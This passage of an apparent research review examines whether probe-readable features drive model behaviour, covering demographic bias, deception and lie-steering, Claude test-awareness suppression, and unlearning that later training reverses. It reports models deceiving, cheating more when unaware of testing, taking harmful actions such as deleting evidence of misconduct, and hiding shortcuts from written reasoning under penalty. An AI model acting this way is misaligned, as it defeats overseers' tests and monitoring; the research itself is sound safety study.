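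As with demographic parity, a small gap between groups can hide individual decisions that depend on race. If 10 of 100 resumes get an interview only with a White name and 9 others only with a Black name, the gap is 1 percentage point, even though race changed the decision for 19 resumes.

A stricter test would compare the edited model's decisions with its decisions on resumes that carry no demographic cues. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison for prompting rather than editing. Telling models to ignore race and gender mostly reduced bias, but it made their answers less like the ones they gave when that information was left out. An intervention can therefore make a model treat two groups alike and still not lead it to the decisions it would have made without knowing the group.

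Karvonen and Marks's experiment is good evidence that the edit narrows gaps in these interview decisions, but not that it erases information about race or gender. They measured interview rates and didn't report refitting probes for either attribute on the edited activations. They say their aim is to neutralize the effect on decisions, not to remove every demographic concept from the model. Some linear information probably remains, because dividing the difference between the group means by σ changes its direction, so removing u doesn't remove the whole difference. For example, if the means differ by (2, 2) and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, then u points along (2, 1). The edit leaves a difference of (−0.4, 0.8), which a new linear probe could use.

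### Reducing stereotypes without losing recognition

Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, kept the demographic information to see whether a model could stop linking professions to race and gender while still recognizing the groups that names are associated with.

The 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 was given lists of eight names or professions and asked to write a label such as "Asian" or "Female" after each. The names tested whether it could recognize race and gender, using 50 names for each of eight combinations of the two. Labels for professions measured stereotyping, because "engineer" or "janitor" shouldn't imply any race. The bias score was the KL divergence between the distribution of the model's labels for a profession and an equal split, averaged over 41 professions.

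The researchers then switched off up to 100 sparse autoencoder features per layer. They selected features either by their estimated effect on the answer (attribution) or by how closely they tracked the demographic label (correlation). An intersection method switched off only features on both lists. These are the results for features found with the name tasks:

| Features switched off | Race: names correct | Race: bias score | Gender: names correct | Gender: bias score |
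|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 0.910 | 87.3% | 0.686 |
| Attribution | 92.9% | 0.599 | 88.0% | 0.644 |
| Correlation | 95.2% | 1.125 | 87.5% | 0.656 |
| Both lists | 95.1% | 1.784 | 87.5% | 0.688 |

Switching off the features chosen by attribution reduced race bias by 34% and lowered name recognition by 2 points. Switching off the features that best tracked race instead raised race bias by 24%. As in amnesic probing, the features that were easiest to read weren't necessarily the ones that caused the behavior.

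The gender score improves very slightly, from 0.686 to 0.644. The scores are presumably in bits, because some of the race scores are too high for natural logarithms. A score of 1 would then mean that each profession always gets the same gender label, and the improvement is like going from a 94–6 split in every profession to a 93–7 split. The researchers also tried a set of pronoun puzzles, using features from the gender–profession task. The results there were more encouraging, with accuracy rising from 69.6% to 79.6% on the puzzles where the right answer contradicts a stereotype.

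Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotyping and recognition rely on independent mechanisms, but their results support this only for some tasks. When the model had to write the label before the item instead of after it, every edit aimed at race increased race bias and reduced name recognition. For education, switching off the attribution features increased bias by 75%, because the model began to assign a bachelor's degree to nearly everyone.

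The most influential features responded to things like dates, numbers and programming syntax. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model treats formal or technical language as a proxy for competence. But the prompts were all bare lists of words that varied little in formality, so these features may instead help the model produce the list. Consistent with this, attribution edits made the formatted output about 30% less predictable to another language model, on average.

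### Associations that the outputs don't show

A model might stereotype groups internally without showing it in its output. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for this in two Gemma-2 models and Llama 3 8B. They computed an expertise direction by taking the average activation for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracting the average for sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic."

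They then asked work-related questions from 20 professions, each followed by a statement such as "For reference, I'm a woman." The internal measure was how far the final activation extended along the expertise direction. The output measure was the answer's reading level, based on word length, sentence length and how common the words were. The model generated 10,000 answers for each demographic group.

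The expertise score was higher for adults than for children and higher for people who worked in the relevant field, which makes sense. But it also varied with race and income. Gemma-2 2B gave White and Black users higher scores than Hispanic and Asian users, and Gemma-2 9B gave high scores to low-income, Black and Hispanic users. Reading level hardly varied with race or gender, but high-income users got more complex answers in most professions.

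Fuentes and Mueller used the 111 IT resumes from Karvonen and Marks to test whether the expertise direction can affect hiring decisions. Adding it raised Gemma-2 2B's hiring rate from 50% to 75%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 25%. In Llama, subtracting it lowered the rate from 95% to 41%. None of the models hired at significantly different rates by race or gender.

Fuentes and Mueller's detailed results for hiring don't support their conclusion that tests of behavior underestimate bias. The average expertise scores of the four race and gender groups did not differ significantly, ranging from 67.0 to 67.3 in Gemma-2 9B. In Llama, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than hired ones. Steering therefore shows that the expertise direction can change the decision, but not that it normally does.

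The evidence from the question-answering task is stronger but still has gaps. The score was taken right after the demographic statement, so some of the variation may come from the words themselves. A control with irrelevant statements, such as "I'm left-handed", would show how much the score varies anyway. The internal and output measures can also conflict. Gemma-2 9B gave low-income users high expertise scores, but high-income users tended to get the more complex answers. Reading level is also a narrow measure of output, and the models may have treated the groups differently in ways it can't detect, such as giving worse advice.

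### Whether a hidden association is a harm

The best reason to take hidden associations seriously is that they may later affect what the model does. In the hiring study, models that looked almost unbiased showed gaps of up to 12 points when the prompt included a company description. Fuentes and Mueller add that hostile prompts and further training can bring back behavior that developers had trained out. They suggest monitoring activations to catch bias before it affects an output. Gonen and Goldberg's worry about resume classifiers also applies whenever someone trains a new system on a model's activations, and the rebound in the biographies experiment shows how large the effect can be.

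On the other side, an association that never affects an output doesn't make the model treat anyone worse. A model also needs demographic knowledge to explain that people stereotype nurses as women, or to notice that a hiring process is unfair. Shan and Mueller warn that removing too much could stop models from recognizing minority names in translation or search. And if any detectable association counted as harm, almost every model trained on human writing would be judged harmful, including those that treat people equally.

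A hidden association is better treated as a risk than as a harm in itself. How serious the risk is depends on whether realistic changes to the prompt or task make the association affect the model's decisions. The hiring study shows that such changes can produce race and gender gaps in interviews, but nobody has yet shown the same for the expertise scores.

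## Deception and test awareness: are the readable features the ones that drive behavior?

An answer alone doesn't reveal whether a model is lying, whereas the words of a biography usually reveal the person's gender. A language model may write that Sydney is the capital of Australia because the prompt told it to lie, because misleading the user would help it reach a goal, or because it has the fact wrong. A probe that separates such sentences from honest answers may detect the instruction, the topic or the model's uncertainty. Editing activations along the probe's direction may then change any of these instead of the tendency to deceive.

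### What makes an answer a lie

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, defines deceit as misrepresenting information the system has, intending both to mislead the recipient and to achieve an objective. Outputs are weak evidence of deceit. For example, a program could flip one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it would output a plan to trade and hide the trade, although neither coin affects the other and nothing in the program favors misleading anyone.

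Language models also choose words partly at random. Suppose a model gives the true answer a 90% probability and a false one 10%. Over many runs of the same prompt, about a tenth of the answers will be false, and a researcher might label those runs deceptive. But the activations before the answer are identical in every run, so no probe could use them to predict the label. A probe on the activations after the answer could predict it, because by then the model has processed the answer, but this wouldn't show that the model had planned to lie.

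Shkolnikov also distinguishes favoring a falsehood from favoring it because it misleads someone. In a stock-trading test, a model that made an illegal trade can keep its profit by denying the trade, while a model that didn't trade gains nothing from a false confession. If the model favors the false report in both cases, it may just be bad at reporting. A preference that appears only when lying protects the profit is better evidence of deceit, though the goal may still come from a role the prompt assigned.

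Few experiments on activations use a test this strict. Most compare honest answers with lies that the model was prompted to tell. This makes the labels consistent and easy to produce, but it also means that every lie comes with an instruction to lie.

### Taking a truth probe apart

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 when it was prompted to answer incorrectly. The model replied "True" or "False" to factual statements about subjects such as cities, inventors and chemical elements.

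The probe direction, w, is the truth-related part of a regression of the layer-20 activations on whether each statement was true and whether it contained a negation. It separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. The probe therefore detects whether a statement is true, not whether the model is about to lie.

They rejected a logistic regression probe because its weights were too unstable to interpret. Accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% whatever the penalty on large weights, but probes trained with different penalties could rely on mostly different features. Only about 4 of the 30 features weighted most heavily without a penalty were still in the top 30 under the strongest penalty.

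The features came from a sparse autoencoder:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here dᵢ is a feature's direction, and fᵢ is how active the feature is on the current input. The probe's score is then roughly the sum of the terms fᵢ(w·dᵢ). Tiwari and colleagues ranked the autoencoder's 16,384 features in two ways:

- by alignment with the probe, which is the size of w·dᵢ;
- by the output's sensitivity, which is how much a tiny change in fᵢ would change the gap between the logits for "True" and "False", averaged over the statements.

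The 100 features closest to the probe's direction and the 100 features the output is most sensitive to had 12 in common. The top 200 on each list had 22 in common. Random lists would share about 0.6 and 2.4. The overlap is far above chance, but most of the features on the first list aren't on the second.

The researchers then deleted features by subtracting their terms fᵢdᵢ from the activation and letting the rest of the model run. Deleting features near the top of both lists changed 13% of the answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Deleting an equal number of features that were only near the top of the probe's list changed 6%, and deleting random features changed 1%. Every output was still a valid "True" or "False". When the researchers ranked the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap was smaller, at 12% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only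 ones.

A further comparison used 16 features in every set:

| Features deleted | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Top of the probe's list | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Top of the output's list | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The size of the edit doesn't explain these differences. Deleting the features at the top of the probe's list removed 13.9% of the activation's length on average, compared with 5.7% for the features high on both lists.

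The first row shows that the result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. A small optimization chose those features by how well they reproduced the probe's score, without using the model's answers. Only 3 of the 16 were also at the top of the probe's list, because that list ignores how active a feature is. For example, a feature with w·d = 0.9 and an activity of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the score, while one with w·d = 0.2 and an activity of 5 adds 1 but ranks lower.

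Deleting the features that contributed most to the score changed almost as many answers as projecting out the whole probe direction, which changed 18.1%. Tiwari and colleagues therefore blame the practice of judging a feature's importance by its probe weight alone, not probes in general. The output's sensitivity to a feature wasn't a reliable guide by itself either, since the features ranked highest by sensitivity did no better than those ranked highest by probe weight.

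### The changed answers were not more honest

The direction of the changes matters more for deception than their number. On 800 statements, deleting 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". Part of this imbalance arose because the model had originally answered "True" 710 times and "False" 90 times, but "True" answers still changed at a higher rate (12%) than "False" answers (4%).

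The model was instructed to answer incorrectly. Before the edit, it did so about 60% of the time, and the other 40% of its answers were factually correct. After the edit, only 33% were correct. These figures imply that about 74 of the 90 changed answers went from right to wrong and about 16 from wrong to right.

If the edit had removed the tendency to lie, the model should have given more correct answers. Instead, these features seem to provide evidence for "True", and deleting them pushes the model toward "False" whatever the facts. The experiment shows that the features influence the answer, but Tiwari and colleagues don't claim that the features implement deception.

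The results also vary by subject. Deleting the shared features changed 24% of answers about Spanish–English translations and none about classes of animals. All of these results come from one layer of one model.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* reports a sharper split between the features a probe reads and those that drive the output, for toxicity in the smaller Gemma-2 2B. Deleting the features that supported only the probe's toxicity score cut the average score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing the next word in any prompt. Deleting the features that supported only the next word changed that word in every prompt but hardly affected the score. The split was weaker for truthfulness, where deleting the probe-only features lowered the score by 29% and changed the next word in 25% of cases. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the same deletion didn't lower the truthfulness score at all.

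Some of that split comes from the design. The researchers chose the second set of features for supporting the next word, so deleting them was likely to change it. The next word may have little to do with the concept. After a toxic quotation in a harassment report, for example, the model might write "removed". Even if deleting the toxicity features doesn't change that word, they may still affect what the model writes later.

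### A direction that separated lies but didn't produce them

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) looked for a difference between a lie and a simple error. One copy of GPT-2 learned to answer questions correctly, but to give a wrong answer whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Another copy learned only the wrong answers. Both could give the same false answer, but only the first had also learned the true one.

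The measure was how widely a prompt's activations spread over directions, calculated as the share of their total singular values outside the largest eight. It averaged 0.165 for the triggered lies, 0.077 for the copy that was merely wrong and 0.076 for honest answers. Comparing against the wrong copy is a useful control for error, but the trigger also lengthens the prompt, and longer prompts tend to score higher.

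To check for this, Nyoma padded honest prompts with repeated "Note:" tokens in Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. The lie still scored higher for all 20 facts. But repeated filler may add less variety than an instruction of the same length, so the wording of the prompt could still explain part of the difference. In another test on this model, answers it made up because it lacked the facts also scored higher than honest ones, so the measure partly reflects uncertainty.

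*Rift* is more relevant here for its comparison of reading with steering. Nyoma described each activation by its similarity to the activations for 48 neutral prompts, so that different models could be compared, and trained probes to tell lies from honest answers. Probes trained on one model and tested on another had an average AUROC of 0.93 across six pairings of three models.

The honest prompts were plain questions, while the lies came with instructions to play a fiction game. After padding equalized the prompt lengths, the AUROC between two of the models stayed at 0.87 to 0.90, but it collapsed in pairings with the third, Phi-3, in one case from 0.96 to near zero. Nyoma couldn't tell whether length explained the original result or the padding had disturbed Phi-3. Probes trained on the fiction game transferred to lies from a bluffing game, and vice versa, with an average AUROC of 0.82 between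 different models, so the signal is not specific to one set of instructions.

To test steering, Nyoma subtracted Qwen's average activation for honest answers from its average for lies, and added the resulting direction to the model's activations while it answered eight questions it normally got right. None of the eight outputs contained the right answer, but they weren't lies either. A question about Mercury produced "Harmony", and one about Everest produced "Snowfall". When Nyoma counted only plausible false answers as successes, the edit succeeded on none of the eight questions, at any layer or strength. Subtracting the direction while the model was lying didn't restore the true answer in any of eight cases.

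Eight questions are too few to support Nyoma's conclusion that deception in these models is readable but not writable. If the edit worked on 30% of questions in general, it would still fail on all eight about 6% of the time. Testing the edit at several layers and strengths on the same questions adds only a little evidence.

The AUROC of 0.93 is also an average over probes moved from one model to another, so it doesn't measure the steering direction, which came from Qwen's own activations. That direction may mostly carry the fictional framing that accompanied the lies, which would make it another confounded direction and would fit the storybook answers. Nyoma also tried a direction from the bluffing game, which worked no better.

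Steering did have some effect on behavior. At moderate strengths, Qwen began to answer that it wasn't sure. In the same paper, steering GPT-2 small recovered the truth to a modest extent. Moving the activations for triggered lies toward those for honest answers raised the number of correct answers from 7.7 to 10.0 out of 20, averaged over three training runs.

### Steering that induced and suppressed lies

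Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, found much larger effects in Llama 3.1 70B. Each prompt contained a scenario and a true fact, followed by a user's question about that fact. In the instructed version, the prompt included an instruction to be honest or to deceive. In the spontaneous version, the scenario only gave the model an incentive to deceive.

Luikham studied two kinds of deception, inventing a false answer (fabrication) and leaving out important facts (omission). For each, the direction was the average activation for deceptive cases minus the average for honest ones, taken at the last token of the prompt. Luikham added or subtracted it at layers 19 to 32 throughout the response. Another language model then rated the responses for deception from 0 to 100. These are the average ratings in scenarios without an instruction to deceive:

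| Type of deception | Source of the direction | No edit | Direction subtracted | Direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Instructed lies | 6.2 | 1.3 | 84.8 |
| Fabrication | Spontaneous lies | 6.2 | 3.6 | 45.9 |
| Omission | Instructed lies | 49.7 | 17.4 | 75.5 |
| Omission | Spontaneous lies | 49.7 | 14.0 | 87.8 |

Spontaneous fabrication was rare, so Luikham tested suppression separately on the scenarios that had produced it. Subtracting the instructed direction brought the deception rating below 50 in 97% of those scenarios, compared with 86% for the spontaneous direction and an average of 35% for random directions.

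The percentages are consistent with 28 and 25 successes out of 29, so this sample is also small, but the difference from the random control is large. The control matters because 35% of the original fabrications disappeared after an edit unrelated to deception, perhaps because some had only just reached a rating of 50.

The ratings are imperfect. Luikham also labeled 120 responses by hand, and the ratings matched those labels 85% of the time on fabrication and 82% on omission.

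These results contradict a general claim that deception can't be steered. Llama is almost 50 times the size of Nyoma's Qwen model. The Llama scenarios contained a fact to hide and, in the spontaneous version, a reason to hide it, whereas Qwen had to produce a plausible false answer to a plain question. Luikham also edited 14 layers together. Any of these differences could explain why only one of the experiments worked.

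### The best place to read and the best place to steer

In Luikham's spontaneous scenarios, a probe on the response tokens identified deception with 93% balanced accuracy. At the last prompt token, just before the response, probe accuracy was 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Yet directions from that token were the most effective for steering, so choosing the position with the most accurate probe would have given a weaker direction.

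The low accuracy before the response has at least two possible explanations. The model may not settle on a lie until it starts writing, or it may represent the coming lie in a way that a linear probe misses. The 93% accuracy is also ambiguous, because by then the probe may be detecting the false statements themselves.

Probes trained on instructed lies scored 100% on new instructed lies, but Luikham labeled those examples by their instructions, so a probe could reach that score by detecting the instruction. When one of these probes was used to sort spontaneous responses into fabrication, omission and honesty, it recognized 99.5% of the honest ones but only 16% of the fabrications and 39% of the omissions. A probe trained on spontaneous responses transferred much better, recognizing at least 92% of each type of instructed response.

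The directions for instructed and spontaneous deception also differed. At the last prompt token, they were almost perpendicular, with cosine similarities of 0.05 for fabrication and 0.01 for omission. Luikham measured this at layer 35, slightly above the layers used for steering. If it also holds at the steering layers, nearly unrelated directions can both make the model deceive, so finding one that works doesn't identify the direction the model normally uses.

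### Suppressing the representation of being tested

Developers test for deception with artificial scenarios that give a model a chance to misbehave. The results could be misleading if the model behaves well only because it recognizes the test. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, therefore suppresses directions associated with being tested and checks whether the model behaves worse.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes experiments with 14 directions. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four were differences in activations between paired prompts, such as one saying that the assistant is being tested and another saying that it is having an ordinary conversation. In each experiment, the researchers subtracted one direction at every token.

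The main test had 100 scenarios in which the model could take a harmful action, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Without an edit, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test more than 80% of the time and never took the harmful action. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made it mention testing less often. Suppressing some of them also raised the rate of harmful actions, usually to 1–5% and at most to 8% or 9%. The previous model, Sonnet 4, took harmful actions about 11% of the time without an edit.

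As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random autoencoder features. This reduced talk of testing less than suppressing the ten chosen features did, and it produced no harmful actions. The random and chosen features had the same length, so the size of the edit can't explain the difference between the two sets. The control is weaker for the four prompt-pair directions because the researchers didn't standardize their lengths.

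In one scenario, the unedited model refused to delete files and did not mention a test. After the researchers suppressed the testing direction, it deleted them. Anthropic takes this as suggestive evidence that unspoken awareness of being tested contributed to the refusal. But the edited model also skipped its usual reasoning about whether to delete the files, so the edit may instead have made it less careful.

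The effect depended on the scenarios. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, suppression led to only one or a few harmful actions. In scenarios about financial crime, the model took no harmful actions with or without suppression. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 responded more strongly to suppression, in some cases taking more harmful actions than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that test awareness explains part, but not all, of the improvement during training.

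### Suppressing a direction is not erasing it

These edits subtract the same vector from every activation, so the differences between activations at the edited layer stay the same. A refitted linear probe could therefore separate tests from ordinary use at that layer exactly as well as before. The experiments show how a model behaves when researchers push it away from one end of a direction, but they don't show how it would behave without the information.

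Results for a later model are consistent with this. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that suppression made that model talk less about being tested but often had little effect on its unspoken awareness. The main change in behavior was that the model cooperated modestly more with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever deploys it.

That increase has two possible explanations. Opus 4.6 may help with misuse more often in real conversations than in tests. Or checking whether a request is a test may be part of how it detects misuse, in which case it would also run that check with real users, and suppression would have disabled a useful safeguard. As thezvi points out, testing which explanation is right shouldn't be hard.

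For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used three directions, one each for being tested, being monitored and behaving differently when observed. The random controls were better matched than before, because they also came from pairs of similar sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about it leaving. Suppressing the three directions reduced talk of testing and moderately increased misbehavior, with the largest increase in helping users with misuse.

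Deception rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. For some types of misbehavior, some of the test-related suppression had only a modest or nonsignificant effect, as did the random controls. Anthropic reports that suppression increased deception more in a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, than in earlier ones.

These directions may not capture test awareness well. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also used a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. The descriptions showed signs of awareness, mostly unspoken, far more often in the audits than in real use, where they appeared in 7 of about 2,700 turns. A probe built from prompts with and without a mention of testing was noisy and agreed only weakly with these descriptions. So suppressing one readable version of the concept may leave another in place.

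### Effects that change with training and strength

Anthropic also tried to explain why some kinds of misbehavior became more common late in Mythos Preview's training. The researchers found that the causal effects of individual features often changed over that period, so the same activity could have a different effect after further training. They therefore could not attribute a change in behavior simply to a feature becoming more or less active. They also found no clear relationship between how much a feature's activity had changed and how much the feature influenced behavior.

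A steering result from one version of a model may thus not apply to the next. This concern applies to the test-awareness results, since Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview suppression experiments on an early version, not the one it released.

The effect can also reverse with the strength of the edit. In some cases, moderately amplifying a feature increased the unwanted action, while amplifying it more strongly led to refusals. In another case, Mythos Preview was searching a computer's system files for credentials, and both amplifying and suppressing a feature for unsafe and risky code made it search less. With the feature amplified, it more often declared the task unsafe and refused. With the feature suppressed, it went back to doing the task by ordinary means.

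Anthropic interprets such a feature as representing both the forbidden action and the fact that it is bad. Whatever the explanation, a drop in bad behavior after suppressing a feature doesn't show that the feature promotes that behavior. A researcher who only amplified the risky-code feature would have concluded that it prevents the search, and one who only suppressed it would have concluded that it causes the search.

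### Newer Claude models

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that test awareness had so far affected behavior only modestly.

The evidence for the newest models is less clear. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which 43% of audit transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10 for test awareness, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. A score of 6 is supposed to mean that the internal readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice. But a language model assigned the scores from those readings, so they don't measure what the audited model would have done without the awareness. As cheema objects, the card gives little or no estimate of how much test awareness changes behavior, or in which direction.

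Changing the prompt can give a more direct estimate. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), peralice told two Claude models that a task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of runs, down from 34%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

These results come from a single task, and peralice calls them very tentative. The experiment also addresses a slightly different question, because it adds evidence of a test instead of suppressing the model's recognition of one. The extra sentence may work partly as a hint that someone will check the solution. But the experiment shows that two closely related models can react very differently to the same information, so we can't predict what a model will do just from how well it represents being tested.

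### Written reasoning

The reasoning a model writes before its answer can similarly fail to reflect its behavior. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

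This result concerns the model's text. Nobody deleted a direction from its activations, and the figures don't show whether a probe could still have detected the unmentioned shortcuts there. They do show that training against a visible sign of a behavior can remove the sign much more effectively than it removes the behavior. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

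## When outputs change but the information stays

Developers use a form of further training called unlearning to stop a model from producing particular knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon or the text of a copyrighted book. Researchers usually judge unlearning by the model's outputs, and count the knowledge as gone if the model no longer answers questions about the subject. But a model can stop showing knowledge that its weights still contain, so this test has the opposite weakness to a failed probe.

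### Editing a run or editing the weights

Most of the erasers described so far change activations while the model runs. The weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same, so the original behavior returns as soon as someone switches the eraser off. Unlearning changes the weights, so there is no eraser to switch off, and anyone who downloads the model gets the changed version.

A common method, gradient difference, trains the model to lower

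−(loss on text to forget) + α × (loss on text to keep)

The first term makes the unwanted text less likely, the second protects everything else, and α sets the balance between them. Another method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), trains the weights so that dangerous text produces activations close to a random direction, while other text produces nearly the same activations as before.

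Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that probes on RMU models score poorly even though unusual prompts can still extract the knowledge. The probes may have missed a nonlinear signal. They also read only activations, and the knowledge may be in weights that the model no longer uses on ordinary prompts.

Deeb and Roger therefore define removal in terms of weights. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization (WHO) dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the correct answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning method. Removal is complete if

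I(U(θ); Y) = 0

In other words, if the WHO had started in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different. This is the strict condition I(h′; Z) = 0 from earlier, applied to weights instead of activations. Nobody can calculate this mutual information for a real language model, so researchers either examine particular weights or try to bring the knowledge back.

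### Finding a concept in the weights

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, looked for concepts in the MLPs of two language models, Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B. An MLP's output is a sum of fixed vectors stored in its weights:

output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …

The vectors v are fixed, while the numbers m depend on the input. Multiplying a vector by the model's output matrix gives each token a score, which shows which tokens the vector makes more likely. For one vector, the top tokens included "Harry", "Hog", "Herm" and "wand".

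Each model has 352,256 of these vectors. The researchers discarded 30% with an automatic score, had GPT-4 rate how clearly each remaining vector's top tokens expressed a concept, and checked the highest-rated ones by hand. Then they added random noise to one vector at a time and asked the model about that vector's concept and five others. They kept a vector only if the answers about its own concept changed much more than the answers about the other five. This left 285 concept vectors, which form the ConceptVectors benchmark.

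The table shows what several unlearning methods did to Llama 2. Token overlap compares a vector's top 200 tokens before and after unlearning. The last two columns measure how closely the new answers match the original model's wording. All scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 means no change.

| Method | Token overlap | Cosine similarity of vector | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
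|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.999 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| RMU | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.157 | 0.204 |
| RMU, enhanced | 0.722 | 0.921 | 0.129 | 0.253 |
| MEMIT, which edits MLP weights directly | 0.813 | 0.964 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Noise added to the concept vector | 0.058 | 0.194 | 0.532 | 0.947 |

Gradient difference and standard RMU changed the answers a great deal but barely changed the vectors. They also changed answers about other concepts nearly as much. Damaging the vectors directly was far more selective, but this comparison is partly circular because Hong and colleagues chose vectors that have a selective effect when damaged. The 0.532 result also shows that much of the knowledge is stored outside these vectors.

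A model could stop using an unchanged concept vector if earlier layers no longer activate it. For ten concepts, the vectors' average activity on ordinary questions was 2.50 in the original model and 2.14 after unlearning with gradient difference, so they were still contributing. Prompts written to get around the unlearning raised the average to as much as 3.51. Hong and colleagues conclude that such prompts work by making concept vectors more active. But the same prompts raised the activity by about as much in the original model, which had not undergone unlearning.

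The better evidence comes from damaging the vectors and trying the adversarial prompts again. In Llama 2, answers about the damaged concept then matched the original answers with a score of at most 0.05, while answers about other concepts still scored 0.7 to 0.8. When the other methods preserved unrelated answers this well, the same prompts recovered answers that scored over 0.4 higher. The ten concepts had unusually specific vectors, though, so most concepts would probably be harder to remove this way.

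### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Training the unlearned model on the forgotten facts doesn't show whether its weights still contained them, because the model could have relearned them from the new training. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by splitting the facts into two groups, such as the years of unrelated events, so that knowing one group doesn't help in guessing the other. They retrain the model on one group and test it on the other.

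They applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, retrained it on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. Their measure was

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods. This ratio somewhat overstates how much knowledge was recovered, because guessing on four-choice questions already gives 25% accuracy. If the original model scored 70%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of about 62%, which is still 81% of the way from guessing to the original score.

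The exception was a set of invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning (a short round of additional training). After two of the three methods, the recovery rate for these birthdays was below 35%, close to chance. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially. If so, unlearning looks more thorough than it is on benchmarks that first teach the model invented facts.

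The test could also miss knowledge if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network. To make recovery harder, Deeb and Roger taught birthdays to the first half of the layers, then trained only the second half to hide some birthdays and keep others. The hidden birthdays were therefore still in the weights. Accuracy on them fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%.

Later training can restore forgotten facts even when it doesn't include them. *BLUR* (2025) found that fine-tuning on harmless text partly reversed unlearning, more so when the text overlapped with the forgotten material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that training on text with sentence structure similar to the forgotten material can bring facts back even when the topic is different.

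### A perfect imitation that still remembers

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can unlearn something by matching the outputs of a model that never learned it. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on both languages until the two models' outputs were almost identical and the bilingual model appeared, from its outputs, to have lost its Korean.

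When trained on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same outputs as the formerly bilingual one, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The formerly bilingual model's advantage must therefore have come from what remained in its weights, not from the outputs it had copied. The same pattern appeared with multiplication and division.

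Training a fresh model takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried adding noise to an unlearned model's weights and then training it to reproduce the outputs it gave before the noise. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation.

Other experiments use models trained without the unwanted material as a baseline, because any model will eventually learn a subject if trained on it. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a model treated with RMU recovered the forgotten knowledge within 50 training steps, while a model trained on strictly filtered data needed 350. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found a larger gap at 1.8 billion parameters. The model trained with the unwanted tokens removed needed 13 times as many tokens to recover as the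 RMU model, and the gap widened as models grew.

Newer methods resist retraining better:

- *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reduced recovery on several datasets, including Deeb and Roger's set of years, but didn't eliminate it.
- *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) did better than common methods but worse than retraining from scratch. Its test used invented authors, so Deeb and Roger's warning about fine-tuned facts applies.
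- In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), accuracy on biosecurity questions was only 26% after three rounds of retraining, about what guessing would give. In a test that varied the number of retraining examples, it was 36% with 60 of them.

The third result is the most encouraging, but it doesn't rule out recovery with more data or a different kind of training. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) found that the six methods it tested tended to either leave the knowledge recoverable or cause broad damage.

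### Erased concepts in image generators

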